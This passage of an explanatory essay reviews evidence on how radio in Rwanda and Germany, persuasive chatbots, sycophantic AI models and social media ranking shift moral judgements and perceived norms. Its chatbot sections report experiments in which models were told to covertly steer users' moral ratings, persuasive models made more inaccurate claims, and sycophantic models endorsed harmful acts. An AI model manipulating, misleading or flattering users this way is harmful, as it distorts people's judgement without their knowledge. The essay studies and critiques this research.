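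The spillovers could also have come from listeners persuading others by repeating what they had heard on the radio. The data can't separate these explanations. But ordinary neighbours talk to each other, as militiamen do, so if talk were the main cause, individual violence should probably have spread too.

Militia violence hardly rose with reception where few villagers could hear the station, but rose steeply where a large share could. This also suggests that the broadcasts did not work only by persuading listeners one at a time, because violence should then have risen more evenly. The margins of error are wide, so this evidence is only tentative.

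RTLM also had less effect where more people had been to primary school. In communes where the share with some schooling was six percentage points above average, the effect on violence was about half as large. This is a little surprising, since Rwandan schools taught ethnic stereotypes. One possible reason is that people who could read had access to at least 30 newspapers independent of the government parties.

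### What the critics dispute

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. In 1991 about 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, yet by the Rwandan study's measure only about 20% of people had reception. Rwandans also listened in bars, in taxis and at work, and many farmed on slopes where the signal was better than at home. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. The German study is less open to this objection because its researchers could check reception against the number of radio subscriptions.

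The objection makes the 10% figure less reliable, but it doesn't show that the figure is too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, the two groups of villages differed less in exposure than they seemed to, and comparing them would tend to understate the broadcasts' effect. The comparison could instead overstate the effect if the measurement error were related to the terrain. Danning suggests that it might be, since a government programme had moved many families to hillsides or valley bottoms.

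Danning also tested whether radio reception helps to predict violence. For two villages picked at random, the full model correctly identified the one with more perpetrators 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% without the radio data. This is a good reason not to treat radio as a major cause, but a weaker reason to rule it out as a minor one, because a factor behind a tenth of the violence may rarely change which of two villages has more perpetrators. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation when writing the article, accepts that RTLM probably had some effect, especially when presenters told killers where to find particular people.

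The political scientist Straus makes a broader criticism in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. The killing began within hours or days in some regions and after two weeks or more in others, and this pattern matched none of his four guesses at the area RTLM reached. The international tribunal for Rwanda listed about ten cases in which attacks followed a broadcast that named a person or place, but even 200 such cases would be a tiny part of the genocide. Straus had also interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, most of whom said that local people had recruited them face to face.

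In the Rwandan commune of Maraba, there was no killing for nearly two weeks after the genocide began. The killing started the day after the new president visited, and within four days most of the local Tutsi were dead. The radio station RTLM had a poor signal there, so the case provides little evidence about the station's effect where people could hear it. But it shows that a visit from someone in authority could start the killing very quickly with little influence from radio.

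Straus concludes that RTLM had a "marginal but real" effect. He thinks it helped hardliners coordinate and spurred on some of the most eager killers, but only because organised violence was already under way. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) restates this position five years after the 10% estimate appeared.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Straus is mostly arguing against the popular belief that radio caused the genocide, and a station responsible for a tenth of the perpetrators didn't cause it. The estimate also doesn't refute his point about organised violence, because it measures RTLM's effect during a genocide and can't show what the station would have done in peacetime. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (Good Authority, 2011) noted this limitation in an early version of the study.

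The evidence supports the claim that RTLM increased participation in a genocide that others had organised, probably most of all among militias, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The 1933 reversal in Germany is better established, though it concerns voting, which is very different from killing. Neither study measured what listeners privately thought or what they believed their neighbours approved of, so both are evidence only about behaviour.

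### Conditions for a fast shift

Five conditions were present in both countries when conduct changed fastest. One side controlled the medium, many listeners were already prejudiced, the state backed the harm, organised groups were ready to carry it out, and opponents had been silenced or were afraid to speak.

The evidence is strongest for the first two conditions because they varied within Germany. The same stations worked against the Nazis under one government and for them under the next, and the same broadcasts had more effect in some cities than in others. The other three conditions applied more or less everywhere in each country, so comparing towns by their radio reception can't show how much those conditions mattered. The evidence for them comes from interviews and the order of events.

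State backing changed what people risked by harming their neighbours or refusing to, and a broadcast that announces such a change is effective partly because it is true. Germans who denounced a neighbour after 1933 were helping the police. In Rwanda, people who killed their neighbours could often keep the victims' cattle and the sheet metal from their roofs, and refusing to take part was dangerous.

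Organised force led willing people to kill. Rwandan perpetrators usually attacked in groups, which averaged 116 members in one of Straus's studies. The men of Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101 also killed as a unit, under officers who had brought them to the killing sites for that purpose.

Silencing opponents removed the people who might have made refusal look possible. By the summer of 1933, the German government had outlawed every party except the Nazi Party and closed all the independent newspapers. In Asch's and Milgram's experiments, where dissenters risked embarrassment at worst, the presence of one or two made other people much less likely to go along.

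Two countries can't show that all five conditions are necessary. Like Staub's cases, both come to mind because they ended in mass killing, so they can't show how often the same conditions occur without leading to it. Radio also doesn't inherently promote hatred. Rwandans later listened to a radio drama that promoted reconciliation.

A new medium can supply the first condition and perhaps, over time, some of the second, but not the other three. A chatbot or feed in a country with working courts and a free press therefore operates with far fewer of these conditions in place than RTLM did. Facebook in Myanmar is a closer parallel, because the army there was already attacking a minority. Chatbots may also be worse than radio at coordinating people, because radio listeners know their neighbours can hear the same broadcast, while chatbot users can't see what the chatbot tells anyone else.

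If RTLM accounts for 10% of the violence, the other 90% would have happened without it. Propaganda may still have contributed to the rest, because the estimate covers a single station and leaves out what politicians said at meetings and what children had learned at school. It also misses any effect the station had on the whole country at once. If the broadcasts encouraged hardliners in the capital, who then sent orders to every commune, they would have raised violence equally in villages with and without reception, and a comparison between those villages would not detect it. But without RTLM, the leaders might have found other ways to spread the same message, in which case the station itself made less difference than the estimate suggests.

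During the genocide, the commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million, and the State Department decided against jamming. The central estimate implies that if jamming had worked from the first day, about 51,000 fewer people would have taken part and about 459,000 still would have.

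## Chatbots and private moral judgement

The radio studies measured what listeners did but couldn't show what they privately thought. In chatbot experiments, researchers can assign people to conversations and ask for their views before and after, so they can measure private judgement fairly well, though they seldom learn what people do afterwards. Most of these experiments are about politics. Two from 2026 directly tested whether a chatbot can change moral judgements.

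### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong read eight short descriptions of mildly bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment the person deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts a third time.

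For four of the acts, the researchers instructed the chatbot to shift the participant's rating without saying so. The chatbot raised mitigating points, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of undoing the damage, if the rating was above 5, and aggravating ones, such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a job, if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, which served as the control, participants chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

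These are the average ratings of the 26 people who heard arguments in both directions and came back after two weeks.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chat about another topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The case for leniency lowered ratings by about half a point, and the case for strictness raised them by well over a point. On average, though, people stayed on the same side of the scale, and those who heard the case for leniency still thought the behaviour clearly wrong.

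Views on punishment changed less. After the case for strictness, the average rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, but only the full two-week change was statistically significant. The case for leniency had no detectable effect on these views.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That doesn't follow, because someone can notice that a chatbot is steering the conversation and still find it pleasant.

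### Where the ratings might have gone anyway

The experiment has a more serious weakness. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion. Someone whose settled view of the manager is a 6 might answer 8 one afternoon because their own boss has just annoyed them. Next time they will probably answer closer to 6. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme first measurement is often partly due to chance, so the second tends to be nearer the average.

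If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, the expected second rating is

m + r × (first rating − m)

where m is the average rating and r is the correlation between the two occasions. With m at 5.4 and r at 0.8, ratings that began at 7.5 would average about 7.1 the second time, which is almost exactly the fall that followed the case for leniency. Ratings that began at 3.2 would average about 3.6, well short of the 4.4 that followed the case for strictness. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but it shows that quite ordinary inconsistency could produce a shift of this size.

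The steady control average of 5.4 doesn't rule this out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ratings could have cancelled out.

In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues therefore divided the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither group changed detectably over the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about did. The difference was fairly clear for strictness (p = 0.008) but only barely significant for leniency (p = 0.045, against a conventional threshold of 0.05). So the immediate effect is probably real, at least for strictness.

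The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, the high control ratings had also fallen (p = 0.005), although no chatbot had discussed those acts. Teng and colleagues note that the ratings lowered by persuasion stayed down over the same period. But if the control ratings were falling towards the persuaded ones, the chatbot's effect was shrinking. The paper doesn't report how much the persuaded ratings changed from the first rating to the third compared with control ratings that began equally high, which would settle the question.

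Some of the reported effect sizes also don't fit the test statistics. The paper uses Cohen's d, a change divided by its standard deviation, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. In a comparison of this kind, d equals t/√n. The main comparison between the persuasive and neutral chatbots has t = 3.514 for 51 people, which makes d about 0.49, but the paper reports 0.181. For the lasting shift towards strictness, it reports 2.269 in the text and 2.069 in the abstract, both more than twice the benchmark for a large effect.

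Several of the printed effect sizes appear to be the standard deviations by which the shifts should have been divided. The shift towards strictness was 1.25 points right after the conversation and 1.48 points two weeks later. Dividing these by the printed 1.576 and 2.269 gives effects of 0.79 and 0.65, which also match the paper's p-values. Both are still respectable effects, but on these figures the effect weakened relative to the variation between people, whereas the paper's abstract describes it as growing stronger.

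Choosing the direction of persuasion by a coin toss, whatever the participant's first rating, would have avoided most of these problems.

### Arguing from rules or from results

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o and randomly assigned people to one of them. One version argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

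Participants judged whether a harmful act was appropriate in each of 20 dilemmas. A person who approves of killing one stranger to save five might care a great deal about the five, or might just not mind killing, so simply counting answers would be misleading. Process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013, is meant to tell these people apart.

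In ten of the dilemmas, the harm brings a larger benefit, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm brings too little benefit to justify it, so both principles reject it. The method then gives each person two scores:

U = (share of harms rejected when the principles agree) − (share rejected when they conflict)

D = (share rejected when they conflict) ÷ (1 − U)

U measures how far someone's answers depend on the outcome, and D measures how far they reject harm regardless of it. Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and six of the ten beneficial ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Someone who approves of every harm scores zero on both, so the method separates callousness from concern about the greater good.

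In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with their assigned chatbot and then gave a final answer. Two weeks later they judged all the dilemmas alone again. The average scores, on a standardised scale, were as follows.

| Score | Chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting harm (D) | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
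| Rejecting harm (D) | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Weighing outcomes (U) | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Weighing outcomes (U) | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score it argued for and had no detectable effect on the other score. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in rejecting harm and d = 0.98 in weighing outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

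The groups started level and then moved apart, which regression to the mean can't explain. This gap is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence that a chatbot can change private moral judgement. The first study had no group without a persuasive chatbot, so it didn't measure how much people's answers would have changed just from seeing the dilemmas again. But seeing them again should have affected both groups equally and would not have created a gap between them.

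Lyu and colleagues may overstate their findings when they take the persistence of the effects as a sign of "deep internalization". Participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have just remembered the answer they had reached with the chatbot. New dilemmas in the last session would have helped show whether participants had adopted a principle or only conclusions about those 20 dilemmas.

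### From dilemmas to policies

A second study, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect extended beyond the dilemmas. It included a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot rejected harm more (d = 0.77) and weighed outcomes less (d = 0.75), while those who talked to the outcome-based chatbot weighed outcomes more (d = 0.67).

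All three groups then rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7, including freer abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed these policies. Lyu and colleagues report what statisticians call indirect effects:

indirect effect = a × b

The indirect effect combines how much the chatbot raised a moral score with how strongly that score went with support for a policy. For the rule-based chatbot, the indirect effect through rejecting harm was negative for nearly every policy, including freer abortion (−0.52 points of agreement), compulsory vaccination (−0.44) and torture (−0.31). Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing are wary of any new policy that might involve it. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable indirect effect on any policy.

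These results are less secure than the change in the dilemma scores. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the chatbots' effect on dilemma scores (a) is an experimental result, but the link between those scores and policy views (b) is only a correlation. People who reject harm in dilemmas might also oppose freer abortion because they are religious, in which case making them stricter about dilemmas wouldn't change their views on abortion. Directly comparing the groups' support for each policy would be easier to interpret, but the main findings aren't comparisons of that kind. The control group talked to nobody, so some of the difference could also come from having 20 conversations of any sort.

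The torture item is the closest either paper comes to testing a norm that permits serious harm. The outcome-based chatbot had argued across a series of dilemmas that good results can justify hurting someone, yet its indirect effect on support for torturing terrorists was only 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.29. The rule-based chatbot reduced support. A single policy item can't show that people are easier to talk out of cruelty than into it, but this one gives no sign of the reverse.

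### How the political experiments compare

The first moral experiments were small, with 53 and 124 people, but experiments on political persuasion have been much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side on average. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

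Firm loyalties seem to move less. In a 2025 Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. David Rand, a senior author on the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", but larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

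Chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports double-figure shifts on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Many people had probably given that proposal little thought, while few Americans were undecided about Trump. If firmness of opinion explains the size of the shifts, a settled conviction that torture is wrong should be harder to change than a view about a teacher hitting a pupil with a ruler.

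The political effects partly faded. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the American election study. If an effect fades at a constant rate and 36% to 42% is left after 30 days, then 62% to 67% should be left after two weeks. The gaps between Lyu and colleagues' two groups shrank to 59% and 74% of their original size over two weeks, roughly as expected. The effect in the Hong Kong experiment did not fade at all, which is unusual and gives another reason to suspect that regression to the mean contributed to it.

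### What made the chatbots persuasive

Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to its user has added little persuasive power in experiments, although many people worry that a chatbot will study its user and find the perfect personal appeal. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving models information about the participant added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

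The amount of information mattered much more. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, moved people less than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In Lin and colleagues' study, too, a chatbot became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts.

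Training also made a small open model, one that can run on a laptop, more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a participant most, and used its choice each time. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted to spread a harmful norm would therefore not need access to a large company's model.

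The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

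How far this applies to moral questions is unclear. Facts alone can't establish that it is wrong to hit a sleeping student, but many moral disagreements are partly about facts, and people who promote persecution usually make factual claims about their victims, such as that the victims are dangerous. A chatbot that produces 20 plausible claims like this in ten minutes might change someone's moral judgement without arguing about morality, but none of these experiments tested whether this happens.

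It is also unclear whether chatbots persuade better than people do. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) asked 200 Hebrew speakers yes-or-no questions about public policy, such as whether to tax fatty food. Participants changed 19% of their answers after a discussion on Telegram with a chatbot and 24% after one with a human. Reading a paragraph written by either changed about as many answers as a discussion. Each group had only 50 people. No group simply answered the questions twice, so some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. The much larger British experiments, however, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written.

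Even if a person persuades as well as a chatbot, only the chatbot can hold a million conversations at once. But it needs a million people willing to talk to it. Participants in these experiments had signed up for a study, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Hackenburg and colleagues consider it an open question whether people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot without being paid.

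### Chatbots that merely agree

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily, is a more common problem than deliberate persuasion among chatbots that people consult about their lives. Most of these chatbots are not designed to promote a particular view.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 AI models. The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers also described thousands of harmful acts to the models, including deception and self-harm. Among replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the act. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and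 newer ones may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such agreement affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

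| | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, with the agreeing chatbot | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair, with the agreeing chatbot | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people had more information about it than the chatbot did. These figures compare an agreeing chatbot with one that did not endorse what the user had done, so they combine the effects of flattery and criticism. A control group that had no conversation would have helped to separate the two.

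People rated the replies of the chatbot that agreed with them about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make them more sycophantic without meaning to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version of the study in Science under the same title, covering three experiments with 2,405 people. According to The Decoder, using a neutral tone or labelling the reply as coming from an AI made no difference.

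An agreeing chatbot and a persuading one would affect a population differently. Suppose that 60% of users lean towards tolerating some harsh practice and 40% lean against it. A chatbot that moves everyone five points towards tolerance shifts the average by five. One that moves everyone five points further in the direction they already lean shifts the average by only one point, since

average shift = 5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1

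It also leaves the two groups ten points further apart. Agreement would mostly divide a population, unless nearly everyone already leaned the same way.

There is an exception, because most people tend to excuse their own behaviour. If chatbots regularly tell people who have behaved badly that they were right, the norm of apologising could weaken among people of every political opinion. But the people they hurt may also be consulting chatbots that tell them their anger is justified. This seems more likely to cause more quarrels than to make society accept harm.

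Sycophancy could still contribute to harm if someone already considering a harmful act gets a chatbot's approval instead of a friend's objection. The chatbot would not have given this person the idea, but it might affect whether they acted on it.

Chatbots can also influence people without flattering or trying to persuade them. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model was sentient, though Google had not intended it to convince anyone of that. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots are a more relevant case. They argued only about dilemmas, never about abortion or vaccination, but always from the same principle. A developer that gave a widely used chatbot one consistent moral outlook, even with good intentions, would push all the chatbot's users in the same direction. This may change a population's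 judgement more than flattery does.

### Whether dilemma ratings measure norms

None of these experiments measured a moral norm, because the researchers asked participants only for their own opinions. Someone who finds nepotism more acceptable after five minutes with a chatbot may still expect colleagues to condemn it.

The ratings are a somewhat doubtful measure even of private judgement. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people answering a dilemma must assume that the harm will certainly bring the benefit and that nothing else could. A participant may refuse to kill one person to save five because they don't believe the five would survive. A chatbot could change that answer by making the rescue sound more certain, without changing the participant's moral principles. However, Lyu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which answers to dilemmas did reflect real decisions, so the answers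 are not meaningless.

Teng and colleagues picked their eight acts because people in a pilot study had placed them near the middle of a nine-point scale, which left room for movement in both directions. But individual answers in the pilot varied widely, with standard deviations of two to three points, so there was hardly a shared norm to overturn. If the researchers had asked about beating a student unconscious, nearly everyone would presumably have answered 9, and the study could have tested whether a chatbot can move people at all when they agree.

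People uphold norms partly by punishing those who break them, so the punishment ratings come closest to measuring what keeps a norm in force. The chatbot affected these ratings least, but its instructions covered only the immorality ratings. A chatbot that argued directly against punishment might have a larger effect on the punishment ratings.

A fairly small addition would make such experiments more informative about norms. After the conversation, researchers could ask participants to guess how other people had rated the act, and pay them for accurate guesses. If the chatbot changed participants' own ratings but not their guesses, it would have affected only their private judgement. If their guesses changed too, they might be treating the chatbot's opinion as a sign of what everyone thinks.

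## Recommender systems and what people think others approve

Unlike a private conversation with a chatbot, a social media feed shows what other people say and how many others liked it. So if AI systems can change a perceived norm without persuading anyone, they will probably do so through feeds.

### How a few angry people can look like the public

Most Americans overestimate how many people post hostile material. In three studies with 1,090 participants, *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) found that people believed 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when about 3% had.

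Part of this error could come from how a feed samples opinion. Suppose a share p of users post only angry messages, and each of them posts k times as often as anyone else. Suppose also that the ranking makes an angry post w times as likely to appear as a calm one. The share of angry posts in the feed is then

(p × k × w) ÷ (p × k × w + 1 − p)

If 3% of users are angry and post ten times as often as the rest, angry posts make up about 24% of an unranked feed. If ranking makes an angry post three times as likely to appear as any other post, that share rises to about 48%. A reader who treats the ranked feed as a fair sample would conclude that about half the public is angry.

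The ten and the three are invented, but the direction is realistic, because recommender systems usually rank posts by predicted engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which moralising posts, toxic posts and attacks on the other side got more engagement than other posts. Ranking software can therefore promote angry posts without being designed to favour anger, simply because they get a reaction.

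Readers then respond to what they see, and the system learns from their responses. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this loop magnifies small early differences. Her example is MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the winners differed between identical runs, and quality predicted success poorly. If moral opinions spread the same way, the one that looks most popular may owe its position partly to luck. However, Lerman's paper has no new data on norms, and choosing a song is a much less serious decision than condemning someone.

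### Learning from likes

The loop also affects the people who post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied 7,331 Twitter users and their 12.7 million tweets. They trained software on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They tested whether users expressed more outrage the day after their outrage earned more likes and shares than usual.

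When the feedback on a user's outrage doubled, the user posted 2 to 3% more outraged tweets on the next day they tweeted. The effect was smaller among people with a long history on the platform, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. Brady and colleagues suggest that such small effects could add up across a network, and that politicians with large followings may experience much bigger jumps in feedback.

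Users also expressed more outrage when the people in their online networks were more politically extreme, whatever their own politics. The number of likes made less difference in these networks, where users could learn from the feed itself that outrage was normal.

Tweet histories can't establish cause, since angry people may choose to join extreme networks. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on an imitation of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. Half of the participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible.

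In the first experiment, the odds that people who had seen the outraged feed would start with an outraged tweet were about five to one. People who had seen the neutral feed preferred a neutral tweet, with odds of 1.7 to one. Outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups, and both groups learned to post more of them. In the neutral group, the odds of choosing an outraged tweet rose by about 10% each round.

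People needed only a dozen tweets to learn what a group expected, and they acted on it at once. But the researchers had told them to learn the network's preferences and had rewarded them for likes. The experiment shows that people can pick up a norm from a feed very quickly, but not how many would choose to follow it under their own names. Brady and colleagues also stress that they measured expressed outrage, and people may express outrage they don't feel.

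### Seeing more anger than there is

If people post more outrage than they feel, readers who take the posts at face value will overestimate how outraged those people are. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*. According to Dolan (2023), in *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*, the researchers found political tweets as people posted them and messaged the writers within 15 minutes to ask how outraged they felt. Other people then read the tweets and judged how outraged the writers had felt.

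In three studies, 650 readers saw more outrage in tweets by 333 authors than the authors reported feeling. The readers did not overestimate happiness. The authors may have played down their anger when a researcher asked, or exaggerated it when they tweeted, and Brady told Dolan that the study couldn't fully separate what authors did from what readers did. Readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more.

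Two further experiments come closer to measuring a perceived norm than almost anything else in research on feeds. The researchers built some feeds from tweets that tended to make readers badly misjudge their authors, and others from tweets that readers judged more accurately. People who saw the first kind thought that the network as a whole was more outraged, that expressing outrage was more appropriate there, and that its members disliked the other party more. Misreading individual posts had led them to a mistaken belief about the group, which is a step towards pluralistic ignorance.

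Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in the original paper's first three studies. After correcting the error, Carriere still reproduced all the reported effects, including the one on how appropriate outrage seemed.

*Amplification of emotion on social media*, a commentary by Goldenberg and Willer, describes three layers of exaggeration: people express more emotion online than they usually do, readers see more emotion in each post than the writer felt, and readers then overestimate the group's feelings even further. If people match their anger to what they think the group feels, they will conform to a level of anger that hardly anyone felt at the start.

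However, a norm of expressing outrage differs from a norm that permits harm. Outrage is one way people enforce moral rules, including good ones, and Brady and colleagues note that it also drives collective action. Someone who wrongly believes that everybody is furious about the mistreatment of refugees misperceives the norm, but that mistake doesn't endanger refugees. The danger is greater when the outrage targets a minority, because a reader could then infer that most people would tolerate, or even welcome, harsh treatment of its members. None of these studies tested whether readers make that inference.

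### Seven weeks on X

The outrage studies used either tweet histories or artificial feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) changed real users' feeds. In the summer of 2023, X offered a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts and an algorithmic feed that added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users through a polling company, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

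Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched some people to the algorithmic feed, switched others to the chronological feed, and left the rest on the feed they already used.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
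| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. Switching it off made no detectable difference to any of these views. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

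The effects of switching on the algorithm are uncertain because they come from only 1,206 people. The 95% interval for the effect on views of the Trump investigations runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004). The movement seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. German radio likewise had more effect on people who already leaned towards its message.

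The researchers also recorded which posts each kind of feed would show. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, a larger boost than it gave liberal posts, which rose from 32.0% to 33.0% and remained more common.

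Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm did this because those posts got more engagement, not because it was aimed at any political result. If so, the shift could go in the opposite direction in a different country or year. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that such effects may depend on a platform owner's preferences.

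### Why switching it off changed nothing

Turning the algorithm on changed users' opinions, but turning it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry through the accounts that people follow. The algorithm shows a user posts by a conservative activist, and the user follows the activist. When the user returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts keep appearing because that feed consists of posts from followed accounts.

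Participants who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative accounts, especially activists. At the end of the study, the researchers recorded participants' chronological feeds, even for people who weren't using them. The chronological feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on whom people followed.

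The opinions in the table fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held similar opinions to those who had been using it all along, as we would expect if the second group had changed before the study began. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who accept the default, and in this study they were slightly older and more often had a degree. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, though the researchers can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

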